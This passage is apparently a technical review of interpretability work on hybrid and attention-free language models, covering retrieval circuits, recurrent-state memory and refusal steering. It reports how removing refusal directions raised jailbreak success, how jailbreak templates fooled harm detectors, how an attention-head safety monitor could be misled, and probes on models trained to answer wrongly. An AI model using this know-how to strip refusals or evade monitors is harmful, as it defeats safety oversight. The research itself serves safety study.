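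The recurrent state holds the information. Copying only the states of layers 16 to 18 from A into B, just before the last token, changed the answer in 99 percent of cases. Copying the input to these layers at the last token changed nothing. But the task doesn't require a long memory. The supplied start of the answer repeats the key, so "mango" appears only a token or two before the reader uses it. The result shows that linear attention can carry the subject of a question across a few words, but doesn't establish whether it can do so across a long document.

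*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such a division of labour is possible in principle. The proof uses a hand-built network in which a Mamba layer's state becomes the attention query, and each key comes from one token and its value from the next. Zeng and colleagues found a similar arrangement in models not designed to work this way.

### Why removing the Address block misled

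In an ordinary ablation of the 9B model's Address block, Zeng and colleagues set the outputs of its token mixers to zero and left its feed-forward parts running. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent in two prompt formats, including the main one, and fell to 76 percent in the third, which puts each value before its key. Testing only the main format would have suggested that the block does nothing for retrieval.

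The reader's attention on the right entry fell from 83 to 6 percent, but attention layers 23 and 27 can also look up the answer. The linear-attention blocks before them carry a weaker signal about which key the question names. Normally the Address block's signal dominates and all three readers follow it. Without it, the weaker signal is enough for the two later readers to find the value, so they still depend on linear attention for their query.

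The same explanation accounts for the transplant, which puts a strong signal for the wrong key into the stream that overrides the weaker signals for the right one. The ablation therefore tests whether the model has a backup, and the transplant tests which signal controls the answer when all are present. A more sensitive measure would also have detected the damage from the ablation. The model's preference for the right value over a chosen wrong one, measured as a difference in logits (the scores before softmax), fell from 23.8 to 11.6 without the Address block.

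The amount of backup varies between models. The table gives averages over the three prompt formats for six sizes of Qwen3.5.

| Model | Accuracy without the Address block or blocks | Answers redirected by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 34% | 75% |

In the two largest models, no single block can redirect the answer. Several blocks each guide their own attention layers, so the researchers had to transplant them together. The 35B-A3B model, a mixture of experts that uses three billion parameters per token, has much less backup than the 27B model, so backup does not simply grow with size. In both tested Granite models, accuracy was 6 percent or less without the Address blocks.

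Testing one layer at a time is also misleading. In the 9B model, transplanting a single layer of the Address block never changed the answer, and removing one lowered accuracy by at most one point. The researchers saw the block's role only when they changed all three layers together.

### The first block's contribution needs no recurrence

Removing the first linear-attention layer, with every attention layer intact, reduced accuracy to 5 percent in the 9B model and to zero in two smaller ones. By itself this is weak evidence that linear attention has a special role in retrieval, because many ordinary transformers also fail without their first layer. The damage also extends well beyond retrieval, since switching off the token mixers of the whole Encode block raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.6 to 1,059.

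Zeng and colleagues tested what the Encode block contributes by replacing it with a linear map fitted to its inputs and outputs. The map processes each token separately, so it cannot pass information between positions. Retrieval accuracy stayed at 100 percent. For this task, then, the block only has to put tokens into a form that later layers can use, and its recurrent memory is unnecessary. An attention layer at the same depth could presumably do this too. Perplexity rose to 44.7, which suggests that the block's other computations matter for ordinary text.

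This complicates the distinction between attention and non-attention layers. A method could work through a state-space or linear-attention layer without using its recurrent state, so evidence that the layer matters is not enough to show that the method depends on that state.

### Moving an Address block into another model

The Address block needs its recurrence. Zeng and colleagues replaced the Address block of a model from one family, Qwen3.5 or Granite 4.0, with that of a model from the other. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet and Granite 4.0 uses Mamba-2. The two families represent tokens differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between them, without changing either model's weights.

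| Donor and receiver | Block removed | Linear map instead | Donor block with mixers off | Full donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite4.0-1B | 1% | 24% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite4.0-1B into Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B into Granite4.0-7B | 0% | 14% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite4.0-7B into Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 21% | 46% |

The fitted maps alone cannot account for the gain in the first three rows. In the controls, a map alone scored at most 30 percent, and so did the donor block with its token mixers turned off. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the donor's recurrent computation.

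The last row is much less convincing. The researchers measured Qwen3.5-9B directly after layer 19 so that later layers couldn't compensate, and the intact model scored 75 percent there. With the Granite blocks, it scored only 46 percent, eleven points more than with no block. Granite4.0-7B does the job in two blocks separated by an attention layer, which the transplant left out.

The two families were trained separately and use different recurrent mechanisms, so the successful swaps suggest that other hybrids may divide retrieval similarly. But the experiments do not include RecurrentGemma or Jamba, the models in which Michalak and Abreu claim that only attention does retrieval. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that all hybrids work alike. It sorts models' predictions by three retrieval mechanisms, and in RecurrentGemma 2B and a one-billion-parameter Granite 4.0,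 nearly half of the predictions fit none of them.

### Which memory holds the text and which holds the instructions

Zeng and colleagues studied how the model processes the question. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested where a hybrid stores the text that the question is about. They gave the model a context, deleted either the KV cache of its attention layers or the recurrent state of its other layers, and then gave it the question with all layers running. The contexts contained a small dictionary, an instruction to answer only in a certain language, or a description of a persona such as a pirate.

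| Model | Task | Both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Key lookup | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Language | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Persona | 69% | 14% | 49% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | Key lookup | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | Language | 92% | 5% | 61% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | Persona | 75% | 29% | 25% |
| Jamba2-3B | Key lookup | 59% | 77% | 0% |
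| Jamba2-3B | Language | 63% | 7% | 55% |
| Jamba2-3B | Persona | 98% | 36% | 75% |

In the lookup experiments, including with a model from the Jamba family, the dictionary entries reach the answer through attention's cache, and the recurrent state can't replace it. This supports Michalak and Abreu on an important point. It doesn't conflict with the Address block, because the non-attention layers were still running when the model read the question and could build the query then.

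The pattern reverses for language instructions. With only the KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the language the instruction asked for but almost never answered in it. Attention could retrieve the instruction, but following it depended on the recurrent state. The persona results were usually similar, though Falcon-H1-7B was an exception.

Deleting one memory puts the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, which might explain some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, so that both memories were intact. In Qwen3.5-4B, the answer's value always came from the context that supplied the cache, and its language from the context that supplied the state. In Jamba2-3B, this happened in 90 to 92 percent of cases.

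The recurrent state also keeps some memory of content. The researchers gave models a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream" and asked whether "sleep" was in it. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes 87 percent of the time when the missing word was related to the list, but only 10 percent of the time when it was unrelated. The state had kept the topic but not the exact words. Michalak and Abreu believe hybrids never develop this kind of vague memory, but a test of recall for one exact sentence is poorly suited to detecting it.

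A technical error can make the recurrent state appear to hold less information than it does. Afendulev and colleagues found that many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when they process several tokens at once, so the model behaves as if it had never read the context. They checked each model by comparing its output from the restored state with its output from an empty one. The zeros in the lookup rows are credible partly because the same state carried the language instruction.

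### What a finding about attention heads leaves out

Studies of attention heads show where a hybrid does its lookup, but not what determines which item it looks up. Suppose a safety monitor tracks layer 19 of Qwen3.5-9B to see which part of a document the model retrieves from. In the transplant experiment, the monitor would correctly report that the model retrieved from the cherry entry, even though the question was about "mango". The heads would be working normally, and nothing in their weights would explain the mismatch, because the cause would lie in the linear-attention layers just before them.

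Studies of attention heads can also miss how a hybrid follows instructions. Finding an instruction in the KV cache shows that the model can look it up, but in Qwen3.5, looking up an instruction is different from acting on it. Refusal could depend on the KV cache or the recurrent state, and neither the lookup tests nor the language tests show which.

Some studies of attention heads could not have found a contribution from other layers because they did not test those layers. When Bick and colleagues measured how much Zamba2 depends on retrieval heads across further benchmarks, they switched off only attention heads, which they considered responsible for retrieval. Their method of finding important heads by ablation, developed on transformers, worked on the hybrid, but this shows only that it transfers to the attention layers. Extending the search to every recurrent head would help, as it did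 in their distilled hybrid. But a search that tested components one at a time and recorded only accuracy would still miss the Address block of Qwen3.5-9B.

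## When refusal steering works on Zamba2, which layers does it work through?

In September 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan reported that they could strengthen refusal in Zamba2-7B by steering at either the attention outputs or the Mamba outputs. Suppressing refusal had a large effect at the Mamba outputs and a small one at the attention outputs. This is the most direct test so far of an alignment method on a hybrid. It shows where steering has an effect, but not which layers carry that effect to the answer. The two are especially easy to confuse in Zamba2 because attention reaches the residual stream only through Mamba layers.

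### Carrying a refusal direction from Llama to Zamba2

Part of the test used a refusal direction from a transformer, Llama-3.1-8B. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the hundredth number in one of Llama's activation vectors has no special connection with the hundredth in Zamba2's. To translate between them, Bosco and Srinivasan ran both models on the same harmful and harmless prompts and computed the rotation that best lines up the two sets of activations:

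$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I}\ \lVert R\,X_{\text{Llama}} - X_{\text{Zamba2}} \rVert$$

Each column of $X$ holds a model's activation on one prompt, with the prompts in the same order for both models. The condition $R^\top R = I$ allows $R$ to turn or mirror the space but not to stretch it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also uses this technique, the orthogonal Procrustes map, to carry steering vectors between models. Multiplying Llama's refusal direction by $R$ gives a direction in Zamba2's space. Zamba2's vectors have 3,584 numbers and Llama's have 4,096, so the map discards 512 dimensions and is a rotation only within the rest.

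The researchers chose a rotation because a more flexible map can produce a false match. An ordinary linear map could give even a random direction from the source model a cosine similarity of 0.515 to the target model's own refusal direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Their claim that a rotation cannot produce such a false match is too strong, because for any two directions, some rotation maps one to the other, and they fitted theirs on prompts that already differ in harmfulness. If both models separate harmful from harmless prompts, aligning these two groups across the models also roughly aligns their refusal directions.

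The researchers ran two controls. For the probe, they refitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, in which Llama's activation came from one prompt and Zamba2's from another. For the removal test, they applied the correct rotation to a random direction, then subtracted any component along Zamba2's refusal direction.

### What the perfect probe score shows

Bosco and Srinivasan trained a probe on Llama to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and rotated it into Zamba2. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The rotated probe reached 1.00, as did a probe trained directly on Zamba2. With the mismatched rotation, the score was 0.52, close to chance.

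This result does not show how much each layer contributes, because the probe read Zamba2's residual stream, which sums the contributions of all earlier layers. The control may also be easy to beat. If the mismatching paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, the rotation lost the distinction that the probe needs.

A harder test on Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, gives better evidence that different models represent harm in a similar way, though there is no such test for Zamba2. The researchers left one category of harmful request at a time out of the data for the rotation and the probes, then tested on that category. Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored lowest on discrimination, at 0.78, and the rotated Llama probe scored a similar 0.75. Across the eight categories, the two probes' scores had a correlation of 0.99.

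Despite the perfect score on Zamba2, detectors at both its attention outputs and its Mamba outputs flagged all 100 harmless requests in one test once the researchers wrapped them in a jailbreak template. The detectors had learned to recognise the template instead of the harm. Adding wrapped harmless requests to the training data fixed the detector at the attention outputs, as well as the detectors in Llama, Mistral and Falcon-Mamba. The retrained detector at Zamba2's Mamba outputs still flagged every wrapped harmless request. The two kinds of output in Zamba2 are therefore not interchangeable for detection, and testing only plain prompts would not have revealed this.

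A good probe does not guarantee good steering either. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that probes kept most of their accuracy when moved between language models, while steering became weaker and less consistent.

### Strengthening and removing refusal

The table shows attack success, the share of harmful requests that a judge model, Llama Guard, classifies as answered. To test strengthening refusal, the researchers used jailbreak prompts and each model's own refusal direction. To test removing it, they used plain harmful requests, which the models mostly refuse, and the refusal direction from Llama. RWKV-6 is a recurrent model without attention, and its token mixer is called "time-mix".

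| Model and site | Jailbreaks, no steering | Refusal strengthened | Plain requests, no steering | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zamba2-7B, attention output | 31.7% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| Zamba2-7B, Mamba output | 31.7% | 5.0% | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B, Mamba output | 98.0% | 5.0% | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | 47.5% | 27.5% | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
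| Mistral-7B, attention output | 98.0% | 14.0% | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention output | 25.0% | 0.0% | – | – | – |

Strengthening refusal worked at both sites in Zamba2. The samples were small, since 31.7 percent matches 19 of 60 prompts, and the Mamba outputs needed more calibration. On 40 prompts, steering at one group of Mamba layers lowered attack success from 27.5 to 5.0 percent, but steering at another group, nearer the middle of the network, raised it to 40.0 percent.

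In the runs in the table, a detector decided for each prompt whether to steer. Without the detector, steering at the Mamba outputs raised the refusal of harmless requests from 11 to 63 percent, and steering at the attention outputs raised it to 99 percent. Because steering at attention made the model refuse almost everything, the system relied on the detector to tell requests apart. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector and steering together did no better than a fixed refusal message triggered by the same detector. The strengthening results show that steering at either output can increase refusal, but the model may not normally use these outputs to control it.

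The Zamba2 results on strengthening refusal include no random-direction control. In RWKV-6, a random push at the time-mix output raised attack success from 47.5 to 82.5 percent, while an equally strong push along the refusal direction lowered it to 17.5 percent. The increase in refusal at that output was therefore not just a general response to disturbance.

Removal had a much more uneven effect. Removing Llama's direction at Zamba2's Mamba outputs raised attack success to 93.3 percent, 70 points above the random control. At the attention outputs, the difference from the control was only eight points. Bosco and Srinivasan call this smaller difference indecisive because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. Comparing the counts directly, 30 of 180 requests against 16 of 180, gives a p-value of about 0.03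 if the answers are independent. Attention probably has some effect, but a much smaller one than Mamba in this test.

The removal test was more thorough at the Mamba outputs than at the attention outputs. At the Mamba outputs, the researchers tried several strengths and chose one that kept most of the text coherent. Their first attempt was too strong, and even removing the random direction gave 85 percent attack success, with more than half of the outputs incoherent. For the attention outputs, they report only one strength. The text stayed fully coherent at that strength, so a stronger intervention might have had a larger effect.

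One comparison reduces this worry. At the same nominal strength as in the attention test, removing the refusal direction at the Mamba outputs gave 60 percent attack success, compared with 5 percent for the random direction, and all the text was coherent. But the same nominal strength can disturb one component much more than another, depending on the size of their usual outputs.

### Does the number of layers explain the difference?

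Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that removal works better at the Mamba outputs because Zamba2 has many more Mamba layers than attention layers. At each site, they measured the distance between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, as a fraction of a typical activation's length. This distance averaged 0.28 at the attention outputs and 0.37 at the Mamba outputs. Multiplying each average by the number of layers gives 3.6 for the 13 attention layers and 24.9 for the 68 Mamba layers, a ratio of 6.9.

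The attention count is right, since 13 of Zamba2-7B's 81 layers call one of two shared attention blocks. EchoLabs33's *Zamba2 7B Instruct v2 GGUF*, the page for a converted version of the model, gives the same figures. *The Zamba2 Suite* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two blocks alternate.

The Mamba count is too low. Hugging Face's *Zamba2*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, labels every layer "mamba" or "hybrid". Bosco and Srinivasan evidently counted the 13 hybrid layers as attention and the other 68 as Mamba. But each hybrid layer also contains a Mamba layer, according to the documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, so Zamba2-7B has Mamba at all 81 depths. If the 13 uncounted Mamba layers resemble the others, the Mamba total rises to about 30 and the ratio to about 8.

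This correction slightly favours the explanation, but the totals cover all layers, and the researchers list only five attention layers and four Mamba layers as steered. Using their averages, the signal at those layers totals 5 × 0.28 = 1.4 for attention and 4 × 0.37 = 1.5 for Mamba. Such a small difference can't explain why one intervention raised attack success by 84 points and the other by eight.

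Using averages changes little. The strongest single Mamba layer had a signal of 0.57, so four layers that strong would total only 2.3. If the attention test covered all 13 attention calls instead of the five listed, the attention total would be 3.6, higher than Mamba's. Adding the signals is questionable anyway, because each is relative to the size of its own component's output, and the sum doesn't show how much that output influences the stream.

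Depth is another possible explanation. All four Mamba layers come before the five attention layers, so steering them leaves more of the network to respond to the change. Depth clearly matters among Mamba layers, since strengthening refusal had opposite effects in two groups of them. A fair comparison would steer equal numbers of attention and Mamba outputs at neighbouring depths, with disturbances of matched size. Bosco and Srinivasan present their layer-count explanation only as a candidate and did not test it directly.

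### Why the steered output is not the route

Bosco and Srinivasan call both outputs write sites, but strictly only the Mamba output is one. In a hybrid layer of Zamba2, as in the original Zamba that Glorioso and colleagues describe, the shared attention block feeds into a Mamba layer:

$$m_l = \mathrm{Mamba}(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l + y_l)), \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l + m_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream, $y_l$ is the translated output of the shared block and $m_l$ is the Mamba output. Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector $cv$ to the Mamba output. The new stream is

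$$x_l + (m_l + cv) = (x_l + m_l) + cv$$

This is the same as adding the vector to the stream after the layer. The vector is added too late to enter that layer's recurrent state for the current token, so only later layers respond to it. These include attention layers, which compute their keys and values from the altered stream, and Mamba layers, which update their states from it. Either type of layer could then carry the change to the answer.

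A push at an attention output takes a different route. In vLLM's source code, attention output passes through the shared block's feed-forward part, with no path around it, and then through a linear map into the Mamba layer. The push could therefore reach the stream only through a Mamba layer, wherever in the shared block the researchers applied it, and it could enter that layer's recurrent state on the way. Steering at a Mamba output, by contrast, doesn't use the layer that produced that output, so the names of the two sites are misleading.

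The same arithmetic applies to removal if the researchers subtracted a fixed amount of the refusal direction, which would fit the adjustable strength they describe. The 93.3 percent would then show that pushing against refusal is very effective at those depths of the stream, but not that the Mamba layers there had written the refusal signal. If the researchers instead cancelled whatever each layer wrote along the direction, the result does concern the layers' own contributions.

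Even then, the signal may have started in attention. Attention's entire contribution enters the stream through a Mamba output, and every later Mamba layer reads a stream that contains it. An early attention call might connect the words that make a request harmful, and a later Mamba layer might only pass the result along. Removing the direction at that Mamba layer would weaken refusal even though attention had detected the harm.

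Most of the five explanations for a successful transfer therefore remain possible. Repeating the steering while blocking the response of one kind of layer would distinguish them, but Bosco and Srinivasan did not do this.

### Steering without mixing tokens

An effect at a state-space layer need not involve the recurrence. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this in Falcon-Mamba, where the output of the recurrence is $C_t h_t + D x_t$. The second term, the skip term, bypasses the recurrent state. They estimated a refusal direction from the skip term alone and steered the model along it there. Attack success fell from 100 to 17.5 percent and almost all the text stayed coherent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 13.3 to 43.3 percent.

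The model adds the two terms, so a change to the skip term has the same effect as an equal change to their sum. The test shows that a direction taken from the skip term, without any contribution from that layer's state, can steer refusal. The skip term still contains some information from other tokens, because the block's short convolution and all the earlier layers have already mixed it in.

In another test, the researchers steered the mixer's input, before the recurrence, so that the change could enter the state. Weak steering lowered attack success only to 87.5 percent. Stronger steering lowered it to 57.5 percent but also made the model refuse every harmless request, and beyond that strength the text broke down. Steering before the recurrence was thus less effective than steering after it. The difference in harmless refusals is weaker evidence, because steering every prompt at Falcon-Mamba's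 block output also made that model refuse 86 percent of harmless requests.

The feed-forward results in transformers support the same conclusion, because feed-forward parts process each token separately. In Mistral, steering at the feed-forward outputs cut attack success from 100 percent to zero, while steering at the attention outputs cut it only to 85 percent at the best strength in the same series. In Llama, where attack success started at 27.5 percent, feed-forward steering cut it to 2.5 percent and attention steering cut it to zero.

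In RWKV-6, a push in channel-mix, the counterpart of the feed-forward part, lowered attack success from 47.5 to 7.5 percent. But a random push lowered it to 15 percent, so much of the effect wasn't specific to refusal.

Zamba2 has no separate feed-forward parts outside its shared attention blocks, but its Mamba blocks contain gates and linear maps that also process each token individually. The refusal signal at a Mamba output could come from these, from the recurrence, or from earlier attention blocks. The researchers did not test the skip term in Zamba2. Detecting a signal inside the layer wouldn't show where refusal comes from either. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe could detect harm in the step size $\Delta_t$ with an AUROC of 0.95, yet the refusal rate hardly changed when the researchers held the step size constant.

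### Write sites and the residual stream

Researchers often estimate refusal directions from the residual stream of a transformer. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that on a new architecture they should instead use the write sites, because the place where they estimate the direction matters more than the place where they add it. To test this, they kept the size of the push the same and varied only the two places:

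| Direction estimated at | Push applied at | Attack success, Falcon-Mamba | Attack success, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The two figures for Falcon-Mamba are identical because adding a vector to a Mamba output is the same operation as adding it to the residual stream just after that output. Mistral is a better test because a feed-forward block lies between the attention output and the end of the layer. The difference between 15 and 23 percent is within the margin of error, but at other steering strengths the two places sometimes gave different results.

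The last row supports the recommendation to use write sites. When steered with the direction from the residual stream, Falcon-Mamba produced broken text that the judge counted as successful attacks. A likely reason is that the stream mixes refusal with other properties of the prompt. The researchers compared the refusal direction with the direction added by jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. In Mistral's residual stream, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.74, so pushing along one also pushed along the other. At the attention output, the similarity was −0.11, which means they were close to perpendicular.

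But directions from the stream sometimes work. Activations in the stream are about eight times as large as those at the write sites in Falcon-Mamba and 28 times as large in Mistral, so a push that is moderate relative to the stream is very large compared with a single layer's output. With much weaker pushes, the direction from the stream lowered attack success in Llama from 27.5 to 7.5 percent without damaging the text. The write sites are easier to use because they tolerate a wider range of strengths. RWKV-6 was the only model in which pushes on the stream had almost no effect at any tested strength.

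Steering Zamba2's residual stream gave unstable results. A weak push along its own refusal direction lowered attack success from 36.7 to 1.7 percent, and a slightly stronger one raised it to 88.3 percent. The text stayed coherent at both strengths, so under the stronger push the model was actually answering the harmful requests. A developer who tested only one of these strengths would conclude either that the method had transferred or that it made the model less safe, depending on which one they chose.

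An earlier Zamba2 result, in which steering the stream left attack success at 36.7 percent, is weaker evidence. Bosco and Srinivasan first present it as a failure of a direction taken from the stream, but later explain that the direction came from the attention output. In Zamba2, the attention output is transformed further before it reaches the stream, so the same vector may mean something different in the stream. The failure is a reason to think the steering location can matter in this hybrid, but it doesn't show that a direction taken from the stream is useless. The researchers report the matched comparison only for Falcon-Mamba and Mistral.

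### A weaker result on the smaller Zamba2

Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the strengthening test on Zamba2-2.7B, which has 54 layers. Steering at the Mamba outputs reduced successful attacks from 59 to 49 of 60 prompts (98.3 to 81.7 percent), and nearly all the text stayed coherent. At the attention outputs, they found no strength that both reduced attack success and kept the text coherent. Steering the residual stream reduced attack success slightly but made the text completely incoherent.

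Steering therefore strengthened refusal more through the attention layers in the larger model and through the Mamba layers in the smaller one. The two models have a similar layout, but the smaller one gives its attention layers no explicit position information. Before steering, the smaller model also accepted almost every jailbreak, while the larger one accepted about a third, so the smaller model's safety training may have left less refusal to strengthen. The researchers report no removal test on the smaller model, so their conclusion that Zamba2's control of refusal is concentrated in its Mamba layers rests on the larger model alone.

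All the results for Zamba2 come from answers of at most 64 tokens, so they are little evidence about the longer answers people usually want from a chatbot. When the researchers let Falcon-Mamba write 256 tokens, the steering that had worked on short answers left only about 10 percent of the text coherent, and no steering strength they tried both stopped the jailbreak and kept the text readable. Zamba2 might do better or worse at that length.

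Some results also depend more on the judge than others. Two people rated a sample of answers without knowing which model or test they came from. For removal in RWKV-6, they rated 5.9 percent of the answers under the random direction as harmful, while the judge rated 32.3 percent as harmful, so the effect is probably more specific than the table suggests. For removal at Zamba2's attention outputs, they found two harmful answers among 14 with Llama's direction and one among 15 with the random direction, too few to settle whether the effect is real.

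Finally, a refinement that worked on Falcon-Mamba failed on Zamba2. Role-play jailbreaks were hard to stop by strengthening refusal alone, so the researchers also suppressed the direction the role-play adds. On Falcon-Mamba, the combination cut attack success from 81.5 to 17.5 percent. At Zamba2's Mamba outputs, it raised attack success to 8.3 percent, although this jailbreak had never succeeded there without steering. A method that works at the Mamba outputs of one model can therefore fail at those of another.

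## What do models without attention show that hybrids cannot?

Mamba and RWKV have no attention layers, so a method that works on them can't depend on attention, which makes them a useful control for hybrids. In Mamba, only the recurrence and a convolution that reaches a few tokens back move information between tokens. If a probe at the end of a question can detect the right answer, those two parts must have combined the information from the relevant words. The same result in a hybrid wouldn't show this while its attention layers are running, because they could have combined the information instead.

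### Steering, lenses and probes on Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three transformer interpretability methods on models without attention. They excluded StripedHyena, a hybrid, because it contains attention. Their closest comparison was between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They fine-tuned both on the same chat data. They also compared RWKV-v5 7B with Llama 2 7B Chat.

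The researchers first tested contrastive steering. They took two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct, and paired the answer that shows the behaviour with the one that doesn't. The steering vector was the mean difference between the two in the residual stream. The largest effect in Mamba was a change of 0.15 in the probability of answers showing survival instinct, and the largest in BTLM was 0.2, for hallucination. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in models of this size. RWKV also responded less than Llama 2 on those two behaviours, but its responses were steadier, whereas Llama 2's did not always grow as the steering got stronger.

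These figures may overstate the effects. At each strength, Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the highest probability of the behaviour when steering towards it, and the layer with the lowest when steering away. Even a useless vector would seem to work under this rule, because some layer will always be above average by chance. The paper has no random-direction control to measure this bias.

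Paulo and colleagues got a weak result for refusal in 2024, using directions from the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan later succeeded on Falcon-Mamba, a larger model, using directions from the write sites. Directions from the residual stream failed on that model too. The 2024 failure may therefore reflect the model or the source of the direction more than the lack of attention.

The second method, the tuned lens, reads a next-token prediction out of a middle layer. It improves on the logit lens by first applying a trained linear map $M_l$ and offset $b_l$ to the residual stream $x_l$:

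$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(M_l x_l + b_l)$$

On Mamba and RWKV-v4, as on transformers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth. Mamba's predictions were worse than the other models' at the same relative depth. The researchers suspect this is because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode and decode tokens, so its early layers decode to the current word instead of the next one. The lens requires only that each layer add its output to a residual stream, so its success is weak evidence about the recurrence.

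The third test measured whether probes could recover the right answer from a model trained to give a wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and a score well below that means mostly wrong answers. The last two columns are averages of the separate results for authorship, addition and subtraction. On these three tasks, both models gave mostly wrong answers when the prompt mentioned Bob.

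| Source of the answer | Mamba, all tasks | BTLM, all tasks | Mamba, three tasks | BTLM, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

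The averages over all tasks include four tasks on which both models still answered Bob's hard questions well, so there was little hidden knowledge to recover. The three-task columns are a better test, and in those the probes did at least as well on Mamba as on the transformer. BTLM's contrast-pair probe averages 0.71 across the results for the eleven tasks, but the paper's summary table gives 0.52, which would make Mamba look much better by comparison.

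Some probes failed on both architectures, scoring close to chance on modular addition and squaring. Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, scored about 0.7 when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 0.54 when trained on a mixture of contexts. Paulo and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that combined probe outputs from all layers to tell Bob's questions from Alice's. It scored 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

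The probe results are the study's most useful results for judging hybrids. They show that a model without attention can represent a correct answer in an easily readable form even when it gives a wrong one. The perfect probe score on Zamba2 couldn't show this, because attention may have supplied the signal.

### What later work has added

Researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to Mamba and RWKV "with varying success", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used steering to improve ability instead of changing behaviour. They looked for a layer that seemed to squeeze varied information through few parameters, then amplified activations in its state-space part. In Mamba-130M, they chose layer 20 and multiplied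 435 of its 768 components by five and another 155 by two. Without tuning for any single benchmark, they raised scores by an average of 8.27 percent across seven models and six benchmarks.

There are reasons to doubt that average. The text reports a gain of 17.5 percent on an instruction-following test, but a table comparing steering targets gives the same accuracy, 72.5 percent, with and without steering. In that table, amplifying randomly chosen components lowered accuracy to 67 percent, so the selected components were the least harmful to amplify, but amplifying them did not help. One of the seven models, Stable-Mamba, includes sparse attention, so it can't serve as an attention-free control.

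### Steering the recurrent state

Steering the residual stream of Mamba rules out attention but not the gates and linear maps that process each token alone. To involve the recurrence directly, Paulo and colleagues also computed the mean difference between recurrent states and added it to the state. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $\delta$ to a Mamba layer's state after token $t_0$. As long as the layer's later inputs stay the same, its output at token $t$ changes by

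$$C_t\,A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{t_0+1}\,\delta$$

A change to the recurrent state has to persist through the decay factors and then match what $C_t$ reads out, so any effect must pass through the recurrence. A single addition to the state can last for many tokens, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector again at every generated token.

State steering changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV-v5. Combining it with ordinary steering of the residual stream usually had a slightly larger effect than either method alone, but a smaller one than the sum of the two. The researchers' explanation is that steering the stream already changes the state, so steering the state as well is partly redundant.

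They also used state steering to control what RWKV-v5 wrote. They subtracted the state for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French". When they asked the model for a story about dogs, they added half the difference just before its reply, and it wrote the story in French. Other pairs of prompts produced a hateful story or a text message. These are selected examples without a success rate, but they fit Afendulev and colleagues' finding that language instructions in several hybrids depend on the recurrent state.

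### Replacing single writes to the state

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) intervened on a smaller unit, the update that one token writes into the state. The main experiments use a hybrid, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and others use models without attention.

Each Gated DeltaNet head in the hybrid stores a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, and each token writes the product of a value vector and a key vector into it. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns single vectors, which can't take the place of such a write. Young trained one on the recurrent state with dictionary entries, called atoms, that are products of two vectors, $p_i r_i^{\top}$. The test removes the model's own write and inserts the most active atom, scaled by its activation $a_i$:

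$$W_t \;\longrightarrow\; W_t - \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top} + a_i\, p_i r_i^{\top}$$

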